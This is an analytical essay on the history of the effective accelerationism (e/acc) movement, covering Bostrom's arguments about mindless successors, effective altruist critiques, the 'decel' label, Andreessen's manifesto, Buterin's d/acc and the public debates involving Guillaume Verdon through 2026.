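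Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, had already described how competition might favour zombies, meaning intelligent beings that are not conscious. He imagines that people learn to copy their minds onto computers, and then to separate out the parts that do particular jobs. A copied mind hires an arithmetic module to do its accounts, later hires modules for language, and finally hires modules for making decisions. More efficient competitors gradually displace the minds that insist on doing their own thinking. The economy might end up richer and cleverer than anything that exists today, with nobody in it to enjoy the wealth. Bostrom fears this loss of consciousness, but he does not object to machines replacing biological bodies.

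A LessWrong commenter defended the Notes by arguing that evolution gave humans consciousness because it was the shortest route to their abilities. That may be true of animals, whose brains cannot copy themselves or exchange parts. Machines can do both, so a different design might suit them better, just as aircraft fly without the feathers that evolution gave birds.

Bostrom considers a subtler defence, that play and humour might survive as ways of showing off, as the peacock's tail has. He doubts this because advanced minds could let an auditor inspect their abilities directly, just as a bank checks an applicant's statements instead of judging their wealth by their watch. Even conscious workers might have miserable lives if the fittest were those that worked without rest to make tiny improvements in some measure of output.

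He also explains why life's record of success is weak evidence that the trend will continue. Even if life had died out on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began, anyone looking back at that record would be living on a planet where life had survived.

Nobody has settled this by experiment, and Bostrom says only that there is no strong reason to expect either result. That uncertainty hurts Jezos and Bayeslord's case more, because they say there is no need to worry. According to Truthdig, Verdon and a colleague called the loss of consciousness in the universe "the absolute worst outcome". If they mean that, even a modest chance of zombies is a reason to learn more about consciousness before building our successors.

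Bostrom argues that a country which taxed mindless labour to protect conscious minds would lose ground to countries that didn't. He thinks only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control this competition. It might be a democratic world government, a lasting alliance or even a self-enforcing moral code. He admits that a singleton could also make oppression global and permanent, and Bayeslord had a similar fear about Bostrom's later paper on vulnerable worlds.

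Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, sees somewhat more room for choice. He notes that competition has caused enormous changes that nobody chose, such as the rise of agriculture, and names three conditions that could prevent such a future: world government, strong coordination among many parties, and a strong advantage for defence over attack. The last requires no central authority, and Vitalik Buterin later proposed d/acc, an alternative to e/acc, to bring it about.

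### Replacing humanity

Conscious successors might still leave no place for people. After Forbes identified Jezos as Verdon in December 2023, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Jezos advocated actions that Jezos thought would probably kill everyone, and considered this good. Mowshowitz estimated that perhaps 15 per cent of people who used the e/acc label agreed. He reported that Eliezer Yudkowsky was unsure what there was to debate, since Yudkowsky and Jezos seemed to expect the same actions to have the same results, which Yudkowsky thought terrible and Jezos approved of.

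Several commenters replied by quoting the Notes. One pointed to the passages about consciousness and called the accusation that Jezos didn't care about it "literally entirely false". Another said Jezos did not expect AI to murder everyone, because he trusted markets and thought a world with less consciousness would be worth less.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things, since someone can care about consciousness without caring whether any of it is human. Jezos and Bayeslord never call for humans to die out. Their wish for intelligence to leave biology behind would be satisfied if people moved their minds onto computers, or if machines left Earth while humans stayed. But human extinction would also satisfy it if conscious machines survived, because the Notes give no independent weight to the survival of existing people.

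Verdon's other statements do not settle the matter. Truthdig quotes him as putting the chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI at "zero or near zero", which is hard to reconcile with Mowshowitz's claim that Verdon expects AI to kill everyone. Yet Verdon also describes the aim of e/acc as reducing existential risk "to life itself, as a whole". By that definition, a universe of thriving machines and no humans might not be a catastrophe. Elsewhere he and his colleagues write that they want humanity to spread beyond Earth and flourish. The Notes support a charge of indifference to human survival, but Mowshowitz's stronger charge rests on what Verdon wrote outside them as Jezos.

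### Replies from effective altruists

Kalish divided e/acc supporters into the "very naïve" and the "basically evil", and declined to argue with anyone who would be content for AI to kill everyone. But Kalish took seriously the other supporters' argument that technology has improved almost every measure of human health and wellbeing, so anyone who expects AI to be different should have rigorous evidence.

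Kalish replied that this history looks good mainly to those who had the technology. Colonised peoples faced invaders with better weapons, and farm animals are controlled by a more intelligent species. With superintelligent AI, humans could be the weaker party. The comparison is not exact, because developers have at least some influence over an AI system's goals, whereas colonised peoples had no part in designing their colonisers. It supports working on alignment more than it supports assuming that the work will fail.

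In another discussion on the same forum, someone asked for the best critiques of e/acc. One person advised effective altruists to ignore the movement because its arguments were poor and it had little power. Another replied that the chief executive of the software company Notion and the president of the start-up investor Y Combinator had both adopted the label, so ignoring the movement might only leave its arguments unopposed.

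A third warned that the more people have access to powerful AI, the more likely somebody is to do great harm with it. If each of 1,000 users independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63 per cent. Accelerationists instead think, as Truthdig reports, that the best protection against one dangerous AGI is 1,000 good ones. Which side is right depends on whether the good systems could stop an attack in time, and that probably varies with the weapon. A software flaw can be patched within hours, but a new biological virus may spread for weeks before anyone notices it.

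### The "family dispute"

Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of both camps, argued in Truthdig that the two are having a "family dispute" and would sit about an inch apart on a five-foot map of ideologies. Both want a vast civilisation that spreads through space and uses far more energy, and expect many of its inhabitants to be digital. MacAskill writes that if future people are sufficiently well off, a civilisation twice as large is twice as good. Toby Ord, another co-founder of EA, says that preserving humanity for ever as it is now might squander its potential. Jezos and Bayeslord are therefore wrong to suggest that their opponents are attached to the human body.

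Some advocates of caution use the accelerationists' label for themselves. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023, described himself as "basically e/acc on literally everything" except the attempt to build human-level AI.

Torres is right that the two sides' hopes overlap, but describes the longtermist goal too narrowly as maximizing total pleasure. Bostrom says his argument also works for people who value friendship, good character or self-expression. Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru group both camps under the acronym TESCREAL, which covers transhumanism, longtermism and five related outlooks. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* questions whether the label is informative. The label obscures a large practical difference, since people who want the same future will act very differently if one expects AGI to destroy it and another puts the chance near zero.

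Torres, though, sees the future that both camps want as the problem, and considers the two camps equally dangerous. Torres places AI ethics, which studies present harms such as biased algorithms and the exploitation of workers, about three feet from both on the map. Citation Needed also dismisses both philosophies, calling them a thin veneer on the technology industry's "same old impulses".

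## From the post to the public fight between e/acc and "decels"

Jezos and Bayeslord divided people into two sides from the start. In the Notes they write that e/acc should speed up civilisation's adaptation "rather than attempt to decelerate it", and near the end they list points against "proponents of deceleration and AGI alarmists". They don't use the word "decel", which later became a common insult for e/acc's opponents.

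By March 2023 the founders and their friends were freely using the abbreviation "decel". In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, Jezos describes e/acc as "a memetic warfare weapon of positivity", meaning an optimistic idea built to spread the way jokes spread online. He aims it at what he calls the "decel psyop", using the military term for an operation that manipulates people's beliefs. He also says "doomercel", which borrows the ending of "incel", so "decel" probably carries some of the same contempt.

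Calling someone an alarmist implies only that they are frightened, but Jezos describes decels as people who want power. He argues that nobody can steer a system with a lot of variety, so people who want to steer it must suppress the variety and slow everything down. He concludes that deceleration and the pursuit of control are "the same goal". This turns the argument about variance in the Notes into a theory of his opponents' motives. Amjad Masad of Replit extended the term to rich people cut off from the rest of society, while complaining that the World Bank and the UN deny poor countries basic technology.

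When someone asked what policies the decels proposed, Bayeslord answered more modestly, mentioning licences for training models and controls on graphics processors. The controls worried him because the supply of chips is so easy to disrupt. But he also said that effective altruists were struggling to convince American regulators that AI mattered at all, and that no serious person expected a shutdown.

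### Allies and critics in spring 2023

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) invests heavily in technology start-ups, was not sure during that conversation whether he counted as an effective accelerationist. He said that society's main problem since the 1970s had been too little change, and that without growth, politics becomes a fight over who gets what. His answer was to "slam the throttle forward as hard as possible". When he asked whether that was e/acc, Jezos replied, "Nailed it."

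Andreessen had not mentioned entropy, or minds that might succeed humans. Jezos was accepting a fairly conventional argument for growth as a statement of his own philosophy. Andreessen did not need the Notes to reach that argument, since he had already called for more building and investment in his 2020 essay *It's Time to Build*.

Andreessen also made the quarrel more political, seeing "the communist impulse" in the idea of intellectuals in San Francisco or Oxford planning humanity's future. As a warning, he cited Lenin, who spent years writing articles that hardly anyone read until the German government put him on a train to Russia with money. When Masad asked how to stop AI-safety writers from gaining power in the same way, Andreessen suggested warning people, or settling in for "a long war".

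On 11 March the founders were still on friendly enough terms with their critics to debate one of them, the AI entrepreneur and podcaster Nathan Labenz, in Moment of Zen's *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate* (2023). For more than two hours they discussed the case for AI safety, whether society would "botch AI like we botched nuclear", and whether humans are now in the position Neanderthals were in before modern humans arrived. Andreessen recommended the episode that day and praised its "superb quality", according to upcarta's *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate* (2023), a page that collects such recommendations.

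The next day the musician Grimes told the founders that they were frightening people. In diyhpl.us' *grimes v. e/acc* (2023), a transcript of the conversation, she calls herself "anti-doomer" and says she had recently begged a powerful lobbyist not to push for top-down regulation. The lobbyist wanted it because of things e/acc accounts had posted, and she thought the founders might bring about the rules they feared. She also says that people at parties now apologised before saying they would like to understand how AI systems work.

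Jezos declined to soften his tone, telling her, "I don't think we will want to chill, to be honest." He said that he and his friends were anonymous underdogs, that executives at companies worth billions listened to their opponents, and that ridicule can calm people who are afraid. Bayeslord was more conciliatory. He said there was nothing wrong with alignment work and praised Anthropic's research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. He opposed sabotaging chip factories or requiring a licence to use a graphics processor.

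Grimes and Jezos disagreed about whether anyone should choose the order in which technologies arrive, although Bayeslord said he was struggling to find real points of tension and Grimes replied that there were none beyond communication. Longtermists and accelerationists disagree about the same question. Grimes proposed slowing AI slightly and speeding up human intelligence through education, genetics and brain implants. Jezos was happy to see people work on those technologies, but he wanted markets to decide how much each should get.

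Within three weeks OpenAI had released GPT-4, the open letter calling for a six-month pause had appeared, and Yudkowsky had argued in Time for an indefinite worldwide halt, enforced if necessary by air strikes on rogue data centres. People who wanted deceleration now had a public demand, and the quarrel would surely have grown even without the e/acc Substack post from the previous summer. The founders' own account supports this. Bayeslord told Grimes that the response to the post had "shocked" them, and attributed it to beliefs that many people already held and wanted permission to express. On this account, the post gave one side of an existing disagreement a name and a set of slogans.

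### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

That October, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) named e/acc's anonymous founders, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, among the 56 "patron saints" listed at its end. They come first because the list is in alphabetical order by first name, with Twitter handles ahead of the letter A. A third account, @PessimistsArc, comes next, followed by Ada Lovelace and Adam Smith. The list also includes Friedrich Hayek, John von Neumann and the fictional John Galt.

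Several ideas in the manifesto also appear in the Notes. Andreessen calls the market "a form of intelligence" that explores and evolves, argues that central planners lack the knowledge held by people at the edges, and endorses accelerationism. But he credits the point about knowledge to Hayek and the "techno-capital machine" to Nick Land, who are both also on his list, so it is hard to tell how much reached him through Jezos and Bayeslord. His line about "embracing variance" sounds most like them, since Jezos often uses the word "variance".

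Andreessen's manifesto leaves out all of the physics, including dissipative adaptation and the will of the universe. He wants growth because it makes people richer and healthier, and he measures abundance by falling prices. He also wants everyone to use a thousand times more energy, but his aim is to have more people with better lives. He thinks the world's population could easily reach 50 billion, and go far beyond that once people settle other planets.

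Andreessen also reversed the founders' position on humanity. Jezos and Bayeslord have "no particular allegiance" to biological life, whereas Andreessen says the techno-capital machine "may be the most pro-human thing there is". Seven months earlier he had summarised Land's view as a machine that enslaves mankind, but in the manifesto he wrote, "It serves us." A reader who met accelerationism through the manifesto would not have learned that Jezos and Bayeslord looked forward to intelligence moving beyond biology.

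The list of enemies grew at the same time. Andreessen never names EA, but he puts "existential risk" first among the names he gives for a "mass demoralization campaign", alongside sustainability, tech ethics, and trust and safety, and later adds "deceleration, de-growth, depopulation". This groups longtermists, most of whom want enormous growth, with people who want less of it and with AI ethicists such as Timnit Gebru, who are among longtermism's sharpest critics.

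Andreessen also says that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that deaths which AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". His argument is close to the case for speed that gives no weight to potential future people, but he counts only the deaths that delay would cause and leaves out any that haste might cause. The statistician Nate Silver agreed with 84 per cent of the manifesto's roughly 108 statements but still objected to its treatment of existential risk from AI.

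### The OpenAI crisis and d/acc

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Two of the four directors who removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to EA, and many accelerationists took the episode as proof that decels would wreck a successful company to slow AI down.

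The evidence for that reading is poor. The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI hired to review Altman's dismissal, concluded in March 2024 that trust between him and the board had broken down, and that worries about safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. OpenAI published only a summary, so this finding isn't conclusive. But neither side in the boardroom was carrying out the programme of the Notes or of its opponents.

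The crisis did make the argument nastier. A few weeks later, Mowshowitz wrote that the discussion had got much worse since the board acted. He added that people asking whether someone was for acceleration or a "doomer" were increasingly replacing "doomer" with "decel", because "doomer" no longer seemed insulting enough.

Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, offered an alternative in the same month. His essay *My techno-optimism* argued that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and proposed d/acc, where the "d" stands for defence and decentralisation, among other things. Better vaccines, cleaner indoor air and software that is harder to hack, for example, protect people without giving an attacker much help. The proposal has a lot in common with Bostrom's differential technological development, but Buterin put more weight on keeping protection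 out of the hands of a central authority.

Both camps liked the essay. An interviewer at 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation rooted in EA, thought it might be the only thing that Andreessen and the account AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes had ever both shared with approval. Its position between e/acc and "decel" was easy for both sides to praise, because someone can support developing vaccines faster without taking a view on whether to build AGI faster.

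### Forbes names Verdon

Forbes identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon at the start of December, partly by matching recordings of his voice. Even Mowshowitz, who thought Verdon's plans might kill everyone, condemned the magazine for it. Verdon confirmed the report and used the attention to promote Extropic. Studio Dirt, a culture newsletter, observed that he was the most recognisable figure in e/acc, which calls itself leaderless, and described the movement's Substack texts "dating back to July 2022" as canonical. By the end of the month, *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space* (Mollman, 2023) had reported his view that the two billionaires had earned the right to shape that future. This is a popular version of the claim in the Notes that capital flows to whoever is useful to civilisation.

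Several people wanted to debate Verdon. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had criticised Andreessen's manifesto, offered to host a debate. After Verdon accused him of promoting worthless cryptocurrencies, Patel offered to stream it live with no moderator, but Verdon declined. According to Mowshowitz, Verdon had earlier backed out of debating Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. He did debate Connor Leahy, who runs the AI-safety company Conjecture, as he had promised. The three-hour recording, *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*, was released on 3 February 2024. In *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy*, Mowshowitz acknowledged that Verdon had kept his promise. One reader replied that Leahy's manner was "not a good look for AI safety".

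Mowshowitz was careful not to attribute Verdon's most extreme position to all of his followers. He put the share who would accept human extinction for the sake of growth at perhaps 15 per cent, but this figure is very weak evidence. He refers to surveys of people who had put "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles, without giving the surveys' size or wording. Some respondents may have been joking, and others may have held the view without admitting it. The figure is compatible with the manifesto's popularity, since most people who adopted the label seem to have wanted cheap energy, fewer rules and better software. There were exceptions, such as Turing Church, whose writer calls himself a radical libertarian and which singled out the Notes as the most interesting of the movement's founding texts because of their physics.

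"Decel" came to cover almost anyone who worried about AGI. When Verdon appeared on the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless, the show notes listed Yudkowsky, Leahy, Nate Soares and Paul Christiano under the heading "The Decels". Yet Christiano had done much to speed up the industry by helping to develop the method of training models on human feedback that made chatbots such as ChatGPT useful to the public.

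### Politics and public opinion

The quarrel then moved into national politics, where it became tied to older interests. Andreessen backed Donald Trump in 2024, but The New York Times reported that a proposed tax on billionaires was one reason. His firm also had large investments in cryptocurrency, which the Biden administration wanted to regulate. Verdon increasingly spoke about who would control AI. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) asks in its subtitle whether there should be a "Second Amendment for AI", by analogy with the American right to bear arms, and says he wants AGI to arrive quickly without any single corporation or government controlling it.

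By October 2025 officials were making similar complaints. That month David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was scaring the public to get rules that would hurt its competitors. Jezos had told Grimes much the same about AI companies in 2023, and the word "fear-mongering" appears in the Notes. But Sacks may not have got the idea from e/acc, because economists have written about regulatory capture since the 1970s.

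Verdon never stopped arguing from physics. In a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), first broadcast on 25 March, he and Buterin began with thermodynamics and entropy and took almost half an hour to reach "the core disagreement". They later discussed open-source software, open hardware and whether to slow AI down. The central question was whether anyone can steer acceleration, which Jezos and Bayeslord had answered in 2022 by telling people to trust the process. The venue was hardly neutral. Andreessen's firm produced the debate and ran it again on its main podcast in April, and a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026) appears beside *The Case Against an AI Pause*, an episode with the same host.

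Mowshowitz had predicted in December 2023 that "e/acc versus decel" would fail outside Silicon Valley. He wrote that accelerationists, who assumed nobody would choose to be a decel, were in for a "rude awakening" once they had to persuade the public instead of other technologists. An Ipsos survey that November had found that more than 70 per cent of Americans, Republicans and Democrats alike, wanted standards for testing the safety of AI. In an earlier Ipsos poll, 83 per cent did not trust the companies developing AI to do so responsibly.

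That fits Mowshowitz's prediction, but it doesn't show that the insult backfired. People can want safety tests without wanting AI to slow down, and many respondents had probably never heard of e/acc. He also predicted that people would move on to a different label within a year, but Andreessen's firm was still using "e/acc" to advertise a debate more than two years later.
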